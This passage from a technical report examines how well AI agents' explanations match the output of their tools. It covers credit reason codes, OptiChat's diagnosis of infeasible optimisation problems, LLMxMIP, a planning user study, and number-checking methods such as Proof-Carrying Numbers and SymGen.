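Many applicants will read a reason as advice. The 2023 circular encouraged this by describing the notices as a way for people to improve their credit status or correct mistakes. But addressing the top reason may not be enough to change the result. If the applicant in the table raised their points for card balances to the average of those who barely passed, their total would be 147, still three points short of passing.

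*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) measures how common this is. The researchers took people whom a credit model had denied, built explanations that highlighted up to four features, and tested whether changing features could reverse the decision. In one case, 41.0% could reverse it by changing a single feature, 36.8% only by changing two or more at once, and 22.2% not at all. The proportions varied considerably between datasets and models, but in every case some people could not get approval by changing a single feature.

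The paper concludes that any explanation would mislead the 22.2%. That is true if they take the reasons as advice. But the reasons could still accurately describe what the model counted against them, and could help someone notice a mistake in their credit record. Regulation B requires only an accurate description, so a reason like "length of residence" is valid even though the applicant can do little about it but wait.

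It is also hard to say what makes a list of reasons accurate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several tests. A sufficiency test keeps only the listed factors and checks whether they still support the model's result. A comprehensiveness test removes the listed factors and checks whether support for the result falls. Suppose a bankruptcy and a recent default are each enough for a denial, and the denial letter mentions only the bankruptcy. The letter does well on sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone leads to a denial, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the default would still lead to a denial if the bankruptcy were removed.

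Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in the score, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They also examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons with B-Shap, and find that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but does not settle others. A lender that calls its codes "faithful to the model" should therefore name the test it used.

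### What a code adds and what it loses

A code is still easier to check than a paragraph. The list is fixed, so a lender's lawyers can review its 23 entries once instead of reading every letter. A program can test whether the code in a letter matches the code on file, but it can't reliably tell whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. If a language model explained "excessive obligations in relation to income" in simpler terms, the code beside the text would still record the original reason. But a correct code doesn't guarantee that the paraphrase next to it is accurate.

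Codes also make it easy for a lender to compare how often each reason appears among different groups of applicants, which fits the notices' other purpose of exposing discrimination. But these frequencies can change with the lender's method. If the lender in the example switched from one permitted baseline to the other, the stated reason for some denials would change from "card balances" to "payment history", even though the applicants were the same.

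The main drawback of a fixed list is that it loses detail. Broad codes group different causes together, such as a payment missed last month and a loan that went unpaid years ago. Two applicants with the same code may need to do quite different things, and counts of that code won't show the difference.

When the list has no entry for the actual reason, people and programs tend to pick the nearest one, as in the profession example in the 2023 circular. The official wording then makes the chosen reason look more trustworthy than it should. An "other" entry avoids the false match only if someone fills in the explanation, and a program can't compare or count free-text explanations. If "other" becomes common, the list probably needs new entries.

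The order of the tests can also hide a cause. Some lenders score an application and then have a person review it. Under the commentary, if the application fails on its score, the reasons the lender gives must come from the scoring. The lender may never find out whether the applicant would have passed the review. Someone could receive an accurate denial letter, pay down their card balances, apply again and be denied for a problem that was there the first time.

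### From credit codes to simulator codes

With a simulator, a program can skip the most debatable step in the lending procedure, dividing a score among factors. If a line reaches 118% and the limit is 110%, the program can assign an overload code from those two numbers, and anyone with the report can repeat the comparison. Grid-Mind's test for new failures needs a baseline, but the same grid without the project is an obvious choice.

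A loan applicant who is 20 points short can gain them on any factor, since a strong payment history can make up for high card balances. A grid project, however, has to meet every limit. If the report lists an overloaded line but omits a voltage violation, the engineer can reinforce the line and the project can still be rejected. A simulator should therefore report every violation it finds, even if there are more than four.

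The baseline problem returns if the agent ranks the violations. Suppose the outage that overloads line 12–14 also raises the voltage at a bus to 1.12 times nominal, above the emergency limit of 1.10. As a percentage of the limit, which is how Grid-Mind expresses margins, the line is 7.3% over and the voltage only 1.8%. But the limit allows a rise of only 0.10 times nominal, and the voltage exceeds that allowance by 20%. If the agent calls the line "the main problem", the reader needs to know which measure it used.

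The lender's model made the decision, so reasons taken from its score can fully explain that decision. An overload code explains the verdict on the solar plant in the same way, but it doesn't explain the power flows behind the verdict. A program can compute such a code only if it has a value to compare with the limit. When a solver reports that no solution exists, there is no such value, and more than one set of constraints may explain the failure.

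## OptiChat: explaining why an optimisation problem has no solution

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the best decision that satisfies a set of constraints, such as the cheapest production schedule that fills every order. If the constraints conflict, the solver returns no schedule, and the planner needs to know which ones conflict and what to change.

Researchers at Purdue University built OptiChat, a chatbot that answers questions about optimisation problems. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Constante-Flores and Li, 2023) introduced it for problems that have no solution. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) extended it to questions about solved problems. A language model handles the conversation and a solver does the calculation.

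### What each solver status supports

Along with any solution, a solver returns a status code that records how the search ended.

| Status | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No permitted solution is better, within the solver's numerical tolerance | "This is the only best plan" |
| Locally optimal | No slightly different solution is better | "No better plan exists" |
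| Infeasible | No solution satisfies every constraint in the model | "The job can't be done" |
| Infeasible or unbounded | No optimal solution exists, for one of two opposite reasons | "The constraints conflict" |
| Time limit reached | The search stopped before it had a proof | "No plan exists" or "this is the best plan" |

A problem is unbounded if the result can improve without limit. For example, someone who forgets to enter a factory's capacity may get a model whose profit has no upper limit. If an agent then reports that the constraints conflict, the user will start loosening constraints instead of adding the missing one.

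After a time-out, the solver may have a usable plan and a bound on how good any plan could be. If the best plan so far costs 100 and the bound is 96, the agent can say that the plan costs at most 4 more than the optimum. If the solver has no plan, "no feasible plan was found" is true but misleading in the same way as "no stability problem was found".

OptiChat's own code can report that a problem is infeasible or unbounded when the solver has only run out of time. For some questions, a language model writes code that re-solves the problem, and its prompt instructs it to copy a standard block. The block stops the solver after 300 seconds and prints the true termination condition, but it also prints "Model is infeasible or unbounded" for every condition except "optimal". After a time-out, the language model that writes the answer receives both messages, even though the solver hasn't shown the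 second to be true.

The prompt's examples also print the objective value under the label "optimal objective value", regardless of how the run ended. If the solver ran out of time after finding a usable plan, OptiChat could report that plan's objective value to the user as the optimum.

### Conflicting constraints and how to prove the conflict

Suppose a workshop has 4 hours of machine time. Order A needs at least 3 hours and order B at least 2. If x and y are the hours for each order, the constraints are

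x + y ≤ 4, x ≥ 3, y ≥ 2.

No values satisfy all three constraints, but any two of them are compatible. Removing the first allows x = 3 and y = 2, removing the second allows x = 2 and y = 2, and removing the third allows x = 3 and y = 1. The three constraints are therefore an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that cannot all hold but can if any one is removed. A large model may contain thousands of constraints, and an IIS narrows the explanation to a few that conflict.

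The reader can check that the constraints conflict without trusting the solver. The second and third constraints are equivalent to −x ≤ −3 and −y ≤ −2. Adding these to the first constraint cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −1, which is false. The instruction "add each constraint once" is a certificate, meaning data returned with an answer that lets a simple independent program check it.

Other conflicts appear only when the constraints are weighted before they are added. If each unit of order B took two hours, the constraints might be x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 2. Adding them, with the third counted twice, gives the contradiction 0 ≤ 6 − 3 − 4 = −1.

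Farkas' lemma generalises this. Write the constraints as Ax ≤ b, where x is now the list of unknowns, A holds their coefficients and b holds the limits. If the unknowns can take fractional values, the system has no solution exactly when there are weights λ ≥ 0, one for each constraint, with

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The addition above proves one half of the lemma. If some x satisfied the constraints, the weighted sum would imply that 0 is at most a negative number, which is impossible. The other half, which is harder to prove, is that every infeasible system of this kind has such weights.

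The weights also identify IISs. When the weights are scaled so that λᵀb ≤ −1, the permitted weights form a region with flat sides. At each corner of that region, the constraints with non-zero weights form an IIS. Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper describes this result, which dates from 1990.

Problems with whole-number decisions, such as how many trucks to send, need a longer proof. Suppose a whole number n must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. If fractions were allowed, 0.5 would satisfy both limits, so no Farkas weights exist. A solver therefore splits the problem into two branches, n ≤ 0 and n ≥ 1. In the first branch, adding n ≤ 0 to the lower limit, written as −n ≤ −0.25, gives the false statement 0 ≤ −0.25. The second branch contradicts the upper limit in the same way. The certificate must contain the split and a proof for each branch, and a realistic problem can have thousands of branches.

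Rounding is another difficulty, because nearly all solvers for these problems use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers during calculation. According to Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, such solvers can't guarantee that rounding errors don't affect their results, and they can't produce independently verifiable certificates. SCIP 10, an open-source solver, has a new exact mode for linear problems with whole-number variables. This mode can record its proof in a file that separate programs can check. OptiChat uses Gurobi, a commercial solver, and the OptiChat paper doesn't describe checking a certificate.

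### One conflict among several

If a new rule limits order A to 2 hours on the machine, so x ≤ 2, the original three constraints are still an IIS, but so is the pair x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 2. A manager given an explanation based on the first IIS would conclude that the workshop is an hour short. Renting the extra hour wouldn't help, because order A would still need 3 hours and be allowed only 2.

The order of the constraints in the file can affect which IIS the user hears about. A simple method, the deletion filter, removes the constraints one at a time. Each constraint stays out if the rest still conflict and goes back in otherwise. If the filter tests x + y ≤ 4 first, then x ≥ 3, y ≥ 2 and x ≤ 2, it ends with the pair x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 2. In the reverse order, it ends with the original three.

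The number of IISs can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, prefer the smallest IIS because short explanations are easier to follow, but finding it takes a lot of computation. They instead use the commercial solver CPLEX, which quickly returns a single IIS that is usually the smallest in practice, though this is not guaranteed.

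An agent that has seen one IIS can safely write "these three requirements can't all be met", but writing "this is why there is no plan" would suggest that fixing this conflict is enough to make a plan possible.

### How OptiChat divides the work

An expert writes the optimisation model in Pyomo, a Python package. OptiChat's language model describes each part of it in plain English, which later helps match a user's words to names in the code. If the optimisation model is infeasible, Gurobi finds an irreducible inconsistent subsystem (IIS), a set of conflicting constraints and variable bounds that would become feasible if any one were removed, and the language model explains it. OptiChat handles follow-up questions differently depending on their type.

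| User's question | Calculation | Source of the code |
|---|---|---|
| How much must change to get a solution? | Re-solve with adjustable limits | Fixed function |
| What value does the model use or recommend? | Look it up | Fixed function |
| How sensitive is the result to this input? | Read the solver's dual values | Fixed function |
| What if this input rises by 10%? | Change the input and re-solve | Fixed function |
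| Why not this alternative? | Add it as a constraint and re-solve | Language model |

With the fixed functions, the language model still chooses which function to call and its arguments. For instance, when a user asks about raising "maximum normal production at facility two" by 20 units, the language model has to find that this parameter is named "pdf" in the optimisation model and select the right facility.

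For the first type of question, OptiChat adds slack variables, which measure how far each adjustable limit has to move, and minimises their sum. In the original workshop problem the minimum is 1 hour. The manager could rent an extra hour, cut either order by an hour, or split the change. All of these have the same total, but the solver returns only one.

One of the paper's illustrative answers doesn't account for this when it says the user "must" raise capacity at the first facility by at least 50 units. The calculation minimised the total change in capacity across all facilities. It shows that 50 units are necessary if only those capacities change, and that adding them at the first facility works, but not that they have to go there.

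The sum can also mix units, so one machine hour counts the same as one tonne of material. Chen and colleagues mention that weights could reflect the cost of each change. In *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that a single minimal repair gives decision-makers too little choice. Their system for delivery routes searches for a range of compromises between route cost and broken constraints, then suggests a change to the requirements for each. Its search is heuristic, though, so it can't prove that the original problem has no solution.

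OptiChat bases its sensitivity answers on dual values, which give the rate at which the optimum changes as a limit moves slightly. Suppose a factory earns 10 per unit, can make 100 units and has orders for 120. Each extra unit of capacity is worth 10 until capacity reaches 120, so adding 50 units would earn an extra 200 rather than the 500 suggested by the dual value. Another of the paper's illustrative answers says that "any unit decrease" in orders leads to a loss of $86.30, which can be relied on only for small decreases. For larger changes, OptiChat re-solves the model. It also declines sensitivity questions about models with whole-number variables, where the dual values no longer describe the optimum, and suggests a specific what-if question instead.

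The why-not questions are the riskiest because the language model has to write the constraint. One of the two worked examples in its prompt contains the wrong constraint. The question is why production cost should not be larger than transportation cost, so the code should force production cost to be larger. Instead, the code forces production cost to be smaller, which is already true of the recommended plan. Re-solving would return the same optimum, and the alternative would appear to add no cost.

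### Scores for the calls and for the prose

Chen and colleagues tested OptiChat on 172 questions about 24 optimisation models, which had about 1,000 variables on average. Twenty-nine people with at least a year's experience in optimisation wrote the questions and reference answers. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 88.9% right, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4.1, 83.1% for GPT-4o and 62.8% for GPT-4o-mini. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

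The researchers also removed the fixed functions, so the language model had to write all the code itself.

| Question type | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 without fixed functions | o3 | o3 without fixed functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a solution | 89.7% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 33.3% |
| Looking up values | 94.9% | 56.4% | 97.4% | 84.6% |
| Sensitivity | 94.4% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| What-if | 84.6% | 82.1% | 87.2% | 92.3% |
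| Why-not | 62.2% | not applicable | 78.4% | not applicable |

Fixed functions helped most where the calculation needs specialist knowledge. Both models could write code that changes an input and solves the problem again, but neither answered any sensitivity question correctly without the function.

Chen and colleagues classed 65% of o3's errors as logic errors, in which the model either wrote a constraint that didn't express the user's alternative or chose a parameter that exists but isn't the one the user meant. These errors are hard to notice because the solver returns a sound result for a question the user didn't ask.

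For every question type except why-not, an answer counted as correct if the function name and arguments matched the reference. Chen and colleagues justify this by reporting that the language model never hallucinated when it explained the output of a correct call, but they don't describe how they checked. For why-not questions, another language model compared the new optimal value with the reference, and the researchers then reviewed the constraints and answers it had marked as correct. So the researchers read some of the explanations, but the score doesn't separately count false statements in them.

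OptiChat's explanations of the IIS were tested less rigorously. The system described a model and diagnosed its infeasibility in under a minute, while the experts typically took 23 to 55 minutes. The experts judged the descriptions for accuracy, breadth and clarity, but the paper reports no scores, only that the quality was comparable to the experts' own. In the study of the 2023 version, 8 inexperienced and 7 experienced users repaired infeasible models with its help, and both groups found it effective. This is useful evidence about the tool, but users who need help to understand an IIS can't easily spot mistakes in the explanation.

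In a sample conversation in the 2025 paper, OptiChat gives a reason that the solver output does not establish. A manager asks why the plan has two recovery centres, which process returned products, instead of one. The model has no solution when re-solved with one centre, and OptiChat correctly reports this. It then adds that two centres are necessary to handle the volume and that one might not have enough capacity. That may be right, but the re-solve shows only that using one centre is impossible. The cause could equally be a limit on transport. An IIS for the modified problem would show whether a capacity constraint is part of the conflict.

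### Why this plan and not that one?

A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question by showing why a recommendation is better than an alternative the user has in mind. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible results of forcing the alternative into the model: it breaks a constraint, it is as good as the recommendation, or it is worse. OptiChat finds out which by re-solving the problem and comparing the optimal values. If the alternative is worse, the user learns how much worse but not which constraints make it so.

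The 2025 method looks for those constraints instead, and the 2026 version, LLMxMIP, has a language model explain them. The method adds one constraint to the original problem that forces the user's alternative, and another that requires a result at least as good as the original optimum. If the alternative is just as good, a solution exists and there is nothing to explain. Otherwise the system is infeasible, and the constraints in its IIS are the reasons. This avoids solving the full problem again. On a set of project-scheduling problems, finding the IIS took a median of 3.3 seconds, against 31.2 seconds for the original solution.

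The main example is a six-semester degree plan that starts in autumn. A student asks why Programming Fundamentals isn't in semester 4. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, runs only in autumn, and requires one of two other courses, both of which require Programming Fundamentals. If the student took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, they could take one of those two courses in semester 5 at the earliest. That would leave only semester 6 for Operating Systems Programming, but semester 6, the last in the plan, is in spring.

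A plan with the course in semester 3, by contrast, would be just as good. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the plan and the course data without an IIS, its answer repeated the question's mistaken premise and gave a false reason for it, that semester 3 would violate the prerequisites. The solver-based method returns no conflict, so it can show the student that either semester works.

LLMxMIP turns each constraint in the IIS into a sentence using an expert-written template. It also links constraints that share a variable, and gives GPT-4o the resulting "graph of reasons". The graph is always connected. If it split into two parts with no variable in common, each part would have a solution, and the two solutions together would satisfy the whole IIS, which by definition has no solution.

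Lera-Leri and colleagues compared explanations written with the graph to explanations written with a plain list of the same reasons. For degree plans, the explanations included 84% of the reasons with the graph and 64% with the list. For project schedules, the figures were 85% and 69%.

An explanation can fail because one reason is missing. For the semester 4 question, the version without the graph gave only three of the eight reasons: the student can take Programming Fundamentals once, and it comes before each of the two later courses. A student could satisfy all three by taking it in semester 4 and the later courses in semester 6. Without the rules about Operating Systems Programming, the explanation doesn't show that the plan is impossible.

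By contrast, two of the full explanation's eight reasons are unnecessary, because the argument about semesters 4, 5 and 6 works without saying that the intermediate courses don't run in autumn. The IIS probably had to include them because the solver handles each prerequisite as a separate inequality for each semester, and the IIS contained only some of those inequalities, which the template then turned into a general rule. An IIS can therefore be irreducible for the solver and still give superfluous reasons in English, and the completeness score rewards the language model for mentioning them.

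The method can also wrongly explain an impossible alternative as possible. If the IIS includes the requirement to match the original optimum, the method treats the alternative as possible but worse. Suppose a firm wants to use as few vans as possible, needs at least one and owns two. A manager asks why it doesn't use three. Using three conflicts with both the optimum of one and the fleet of two. If the solver returns the conflict with the optimum, the agent will explain that three vans are possible but wasteful, although the firm has only two. Testing the alternative once without the requirement to match the optimum would show whether it is possible.

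The completeness score measures which reasons the text mentions, not whether the text relates them correctly. According to the abstract, the graph also reduces errors, but the reported metrics cover only completeness, length and readability. Lera-Leri and colleagues have not yet run their planned study with students.

### A user study of planning explanations

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) did test language-model explanations on people. Participants planned a family's afternoon that was too short to fit every activity. Each activity was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for scoring close to the maximum of 27.

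The software explained conflicts between goals. If cooking dinner and taking the children to a match would each take the whole evening, those two goals are a minimal conflict, the planning counterpart of an IIS. Dropping either one is a minimal correction. The main task had 19 goals, which produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, so a short answer could include only a selection or summary of them.

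Fouilhé and colleagues randomly assigned 131 people to two interfaces. In one, 65 participants chose from fixed questions and received templated answers. In the other, 66 participants could ask anything, and GPT-4.1-mini translated their questions for the planning software and put the software's results into words. Both groups had 15 minutes.

The language-model group scored 20.8 points on average and the template group 20.5, with standard deviations above 4 in both. Ten people in the first group and nine in the second reached the maximum score. The language-model group gave significantly higher ratings on the two questions about how helpful the explanations were, but the study found no clear evidence that the conversation helped them plan better.

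In the language-model group, people who asked more questions scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), but there was no such link in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that people who engage with the interface benefit more from it. It could also mean that more motivated participants both asked more questions and planned better.

They reviewed 100 of the questions by hand and found that the language model had identified the type and subject correctly in 91. Some of the failures matter for grounding because the model treated a new question as a follow-up and passed it straight to the part that writes answers, without asking the planning software for a new result. Fouilhé and colleagues treated the accuracy of the summarised explanations as outside the paper's scope. This is a missed opportunity, because the same software produced the conflicts for both groups, so the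 generated answers could have been checked against the template ones.

### The six sentences as an optimisation problem

Engineers could also treat the study of the solar plant at bus 14 as an optimisation problem by approximating the power flows with linear equations. The solver would search for a way to run the grid with 50 MW from the plant and every line within its limit after the outage, and would report that none exists.

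This approach helps most with sentence 5, the claim that a 40 MW plant would be approved. OptiChat could change the size to 40 MW and re-solve, or use slack to find the smallest reduction that works. But as with Grid-Mind's capacity search, the calculation runs only if something triggers it.

An IIS would also provide some evidence about sentence 4, which blames the lack of another route to the city. It might contain the limit on line 12–14 together with the equations that balance the flow at nearby buses. If no constraint in it concerned the city, the sentence would have no support from that IIS, though another IIS might still involve the city. (MechSim, an epidemic and supply-chain system, tests causal claims by re-running a simulator.)

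None of the systems compares its final text with the solver's output, so none would catch the error in sentence 2, which gives 112% instead of 118%, or in sentence 3, which names line 13–15 as the overloaded line. A program could catch the error in sentence 3 by checking whether the limit mentioned there belongs to the IIS. In OptiChat, the user has little chance of noticing either error. The model that writes the answer is instructed to summarise the technical results because the user can't see them.

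Sentence 6, about stability, would pass as well. The optimisation problem contains no stability constraint, so neither "optimal" nor "infeasible" says anything about stability.

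## Proof-Carrying Numbers: checking each figure before it is shown

Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN) is a protocol that checks each number in an agent's answer against the tool output before the answer appears on screen. Solatorio (2025) proposed it at the World Bank, in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, for chatbots that quote official statistics. Such a chatbot might put Philippine economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. A citation doesn't prevent this error, because the chatbot can link to the right dataset and still give the wrong number.

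### The claim record and the tag

When the agent requests data, the source returns each value as a claim, a record of the form

c = ⟨identifier, indicator, entity, time, v*, u, m⟩,

where v* is the reference value, u is its unit and m holds metadata such as the dataset version. For the rejected solar plant, a simulator could return

⟨c17, line loading, line 12–14, none, 118, %, loss of line 13–15⟩.

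An indicator, a country and a year are usually enough to identify a national statistic. A simulated value also depends on the scenario, so its metadata would have to include the outage and the run number.

The prompt instructs the model to wrap every number it takes from a tool in a tag that contains the claim's identifier. For example, the model would write 118 inside a tag for c17. Before displaying the answer, the interface looks up c17 and compares the tagged number with v*, using a policy that lists the permitted matching rules. If the number matches, the interface labels it "verified" and adds a mark with details of the source. If it doesn't, the interface labels it "flagged" and shows it with a warning. A number without a tag is "bare" and appears with no mark.

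The name alludes to proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a safety proof that the receiving computer checks. The "proof" in PCN is only a comparison with a stored value. A PCN mark shows only that a figure matches what the simulator returned, whereas the Farkas weights in the workshop example let a reader confirm the conflict without trusting the solver.

This is still much more precise than Grid-Mind's pattern scan, which accepts every number once any analytical tool has run. PCN also handles follow-up questions better. If the agent correctly repeats the 118% in a later turn, the number passes as long as the software has kept the claim. But an outdated figure can pass the same way. Suppose the user adds a heavier cable to the model and a new run gives a loading of 96%. The old 118% still has a valid claim, and Solatorio's sample code has no rule for retiring it.

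### Four matching rules

In the table, v̂ is the displayed number after conversion to the claim's unit.

| Rule | Condition | Applied to a loading of 118% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v̂ = v* | Only 118 passes |
| Rounded to d decimal places | round_d(v̂) = round_d(v*) | With d = 0, 118 and 118.4 pass and 112 fails |
| Alias | v̂ · s = v* for some permitted scale s | If the simulator stores 1.18, then 118 passes with s = 0.01 |
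| Tolerance | v̂ is within max(δ, ρ·v*) of v* (for positive v*), and the text has a qualifier such as "about" | With δ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, "about 117" passes and "117" fails |

The exact rule is stricter than most applications need. In Solatorio's demonstration, the data source returned a growth rate of 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69, and the interface displayed a warning. If a simulator stored the line loading as 117.9634, the correct sentence about the solar plant would trigger the same warning.

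The rounding rule rounds both the displayed and the true value, so it accepts larger errors than it appears to. At whole-number precision, a displayed 6.4 passes against a true 5.7 because both round to 6. On the grid, a displayed loading of 109.6% would pass against a true loading of 110.4%, so the reader would see a verified number on the wrong side of the 110% limit. The rule can also reject a correctly rounded figure. A displayed 5.5 matches a true 5.47 to one decimal place, but it fails at whole-number precision because 5.5 rounds to 6 and 5.47 rounds to 5.

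A better rule would round the stored value to as many decimal places as the displayed number has and require the two to be equal. For a stored 5.7, it would accept 6 and 5.7 and reject 6.4.

As written, the alias rule doesn't check which scale word appears in the text. If the policy permits a factor of 1,000, "50 kW" passes for a plant of 50,000 kW. An implementation should accept that factor only when the text contains "thousand" or an equivalent. The tolerance rule depends on the tolerances the developer chooses. A tolerance of 6% would verify "about 112%" against a value of 118%, since 112 is about 5.1% below 118.

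### What the theorems guarantee

Solatorio's soundness theorem states that if the software labels a number verified, some claim in the set matches that number under the policy. The fail-closed theorem states that the software labels a number unverified if the number has no valid tag, its tag refers to a claim that doesn't exist, or the match fails.

Both hold almost by construction, because the program assigns the "verified" label in a single place, after a successful match, and treats everything else as unverified. A programmer could see most of what the proofs show by reading the code. The property is still useful, because the model can't label its own figures as verified, and if it ignores the protocol, its figures are treated as unverified.

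Solatorio concludes from the soundness theorem that no fabricated value can receive the mark, but the theorem shows only that a marked number satisfied the policy. The 6.4 in the growth example is not in any data source, yet it passes under a whole-number policy.

Another result, monotonicity, states that tightening a policy never adds verified numbers. This holds if tightening means removing some of the permitted rules, but not if it means requiring more decimal places. For example, 5.5 fails against 5.47 when both are rounded to whole numbers, but passes when they are rounded to one decimal place.

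A theorem about spoofing also establishes that the software's label doesn't change if the model types a tick or the word "verified". But the reader sees the screen, not the label, so a tick that the model types after a bare number could look genuine unless the interface removes it. The sample code cleans up only the text inside tags. Claims can carry digital signatures to expose tampering with the stored values, but signing a value is not the same as signing a record of the tool call.

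### The right number in the wrong sentence

The matching rules check the value and unit in a claim but ignore the entity, the indicator and the time. Sentence 3 therefore passes if the model tags the 118% with c17, even though the sentence attributes the figure to line 13–15 and the record names line 12–14. In a milder case from Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the returned data identifies the figure as a projection.

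Current models choose the wrong figure from a source more often than they miscopy digits. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) gave 540 questions about US company filings to agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One question asked how many shares of a games company the Point72 investment group held. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which the filing gives as the holding of a single member firm. The group held 2,854,645.

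Across all the questions, 95.2 to 99.0% of the scored claims had the right digits and arithmetic. But 5.3 to 14.9% passed that check and still referred to the wrong company, quantity, period, unit or group. These errors made up 67.5 to 81.8% of each agent's failing claims. The share is this high partly because Zhu and colleagues include correct arithmetic that leads to a result different from the reference answer. Without those cases, it is 54 to 72%. A financial analyst who reviewed 360 of the claims found that the automatic scorer made mistakes in both directions, but saw the same overall pattern.

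Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found something similar in scientific papers written by AI agents. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only searched the files for the value would have accepted 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

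PCN is stricter than such a search because the number must match one particular claim. It catches a model that quotes a number from one run and tags it with another, provided the values differ. But if the model has confused the two runs, it will probably take both the number and the tag from the wrong one.

To find such errors, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that uses the words around a number to work out which result the number should come from. Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were traceable to the right source. But it certified only 23% of all the claims, and the annotators judged most of the rest traceable too, so a lack of certification is weak evidence that a number is wrong.

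PCN would make this check easier because the claim already contains the entity. The software could require any sentence that uses c17 to mention line 12–14. Sentence 3 doesn't mention that line, so it would fail. But a sentence that mentioned both lines and swapped their roles would still pass.

### How often models tag correctly

PCN is useful only if models tag most of their numbers and choose the right identifiers. Solatorio did not measure either, and mentions "reasonable recall" in early experiments without giving figures. In a World Bank blog post, *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, Solatorio acknowledges that a model may disregard instructions to follow the PCN format.

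Research on related tasks suggests what could go wrong. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) asked models which lines of a text supported their answers, then tested whether those lines were enough to reproduce the answers. The lines were sufficient in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are older models, and finding the relevant lines in a document is harder than copying an identifier printed next to a value. *GenProve* (2026), which trains models to insert source tags as they write, illustrates three kinds of failure: tags that become misaligned with the text, factual sentences with no tag, and tags that point to the wrong source.

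The World Bank has since implemented the protocol in an open-source library, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, which includes Python and TypeScript packages and components for displaying the marks. The library's introduction describes PCN as "formally verified", but the proofs in Solatorio's paper are short sketches about the protocol, not machine-checked proofs of the code. The World Bank also offers PCN as an option in Data360 Chat, its chatbot for development statistics. Neither the library's introduction nor the chatbot's user guide reports how often models tag correctly.

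The World Bank's guide *Data analysis (Data360)* warns that PCN is "not legal or audit sign-off". It also suggests that users ask the assistant which tool result a surprising number came from. This is a poor check because the same model generates the reply. Opening the record behind the number's tag is a better check.

### SymGen: the model names the field

Another approach stops the model from typing the numbers at all. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as SymGen. The model receives the data as JSON and writes a field's name in double curly brackets where the value should go. Ordinary software then replaces each name with its value. An agent explaining the rejected plant would write the name of the loading field, and the software would insert 118.

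The researchers tested SymGen with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly on summaries of basketball games. With either model, more than 99.5% of the references in 20 of the games pointed to the right field. A simple program that searched the data for matching values was right only 35 to 46% of the time, because many basketball statistics share the same value.

That is encouraging for PCN, but the two tasks differ. SymGen's field names describe their contents, whereas the identifier in Solatorio's demonstration was "0328". The accuracy score also covers only the references the models made, so it doesn't measure how many numbers they typed without a reference.

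SymGen has drawbacks. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the reader sees "undefined", which happened in up to 4% of the texts in a test condition. In up to 2%, a syntax error made the whole text unreadable. The short biographies were about as good as ordinary model-written ones when the prompt included examples, but the basketball summaries were generally less similar to the human-written references.

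Reasoning about values can also be harder when the model writes their names. On questions that compared companies' finances, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers fell from 94% to 66% when it used SymGen without examples, and GPT-4's fell from 94% to 88%. In one case the model referred to all the right values but chose the wrong one as the largest.

SymGen also lets the model do arithmetic inside a reference, and in another case the model added one to values that were already correct. A stricter version could allow only calculations that a developer has written and tested.

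To test whether the references help people, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 participants to check game summaries against tables of statistics. Each participant checked four summaries. In two of them, hovering over a number revealed the field it came from. The researchers had introduced an error into some summaries by swapping one field for another with a similar value.

Participants took an average of 1.98 minutes with the references and 2.50 minutes without them, about 20% less. They also felt about 5% more confident, but they were no better at identifying errors. This matters for PCN because it relies on the reader in the same way. The hover text showed which field had supplied each number, and a reader using PCN likewise has to notice that c17 belongs to a different line.

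### Templates: the model writes nothing

For a fully templated explanation, a developer writes one sentence for each reason code, with gaps for the values. The sentence for an overload might be "The [size] plant at [bus] fails the outage test: [line] reaches [loading] of its rating after the loss of [outage], and the limit is [limit]." The software fills the gaps, and the same report always produces the same sentence.

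Reviewers can check the full set of templates once, as a lender's lawyers can check a list of reason codes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues accept that carefully engineered templates can guarantee against hallucinations, but object that they take a lot of manual work, fit only one domain and can sound robotic. A mistake in a template also recurs in every report that uses it. For example, if a developer makes the entry "not made" print as "no stability problem was found", that misleading statement will appear with every conventional generator that Grid-Mind approves.

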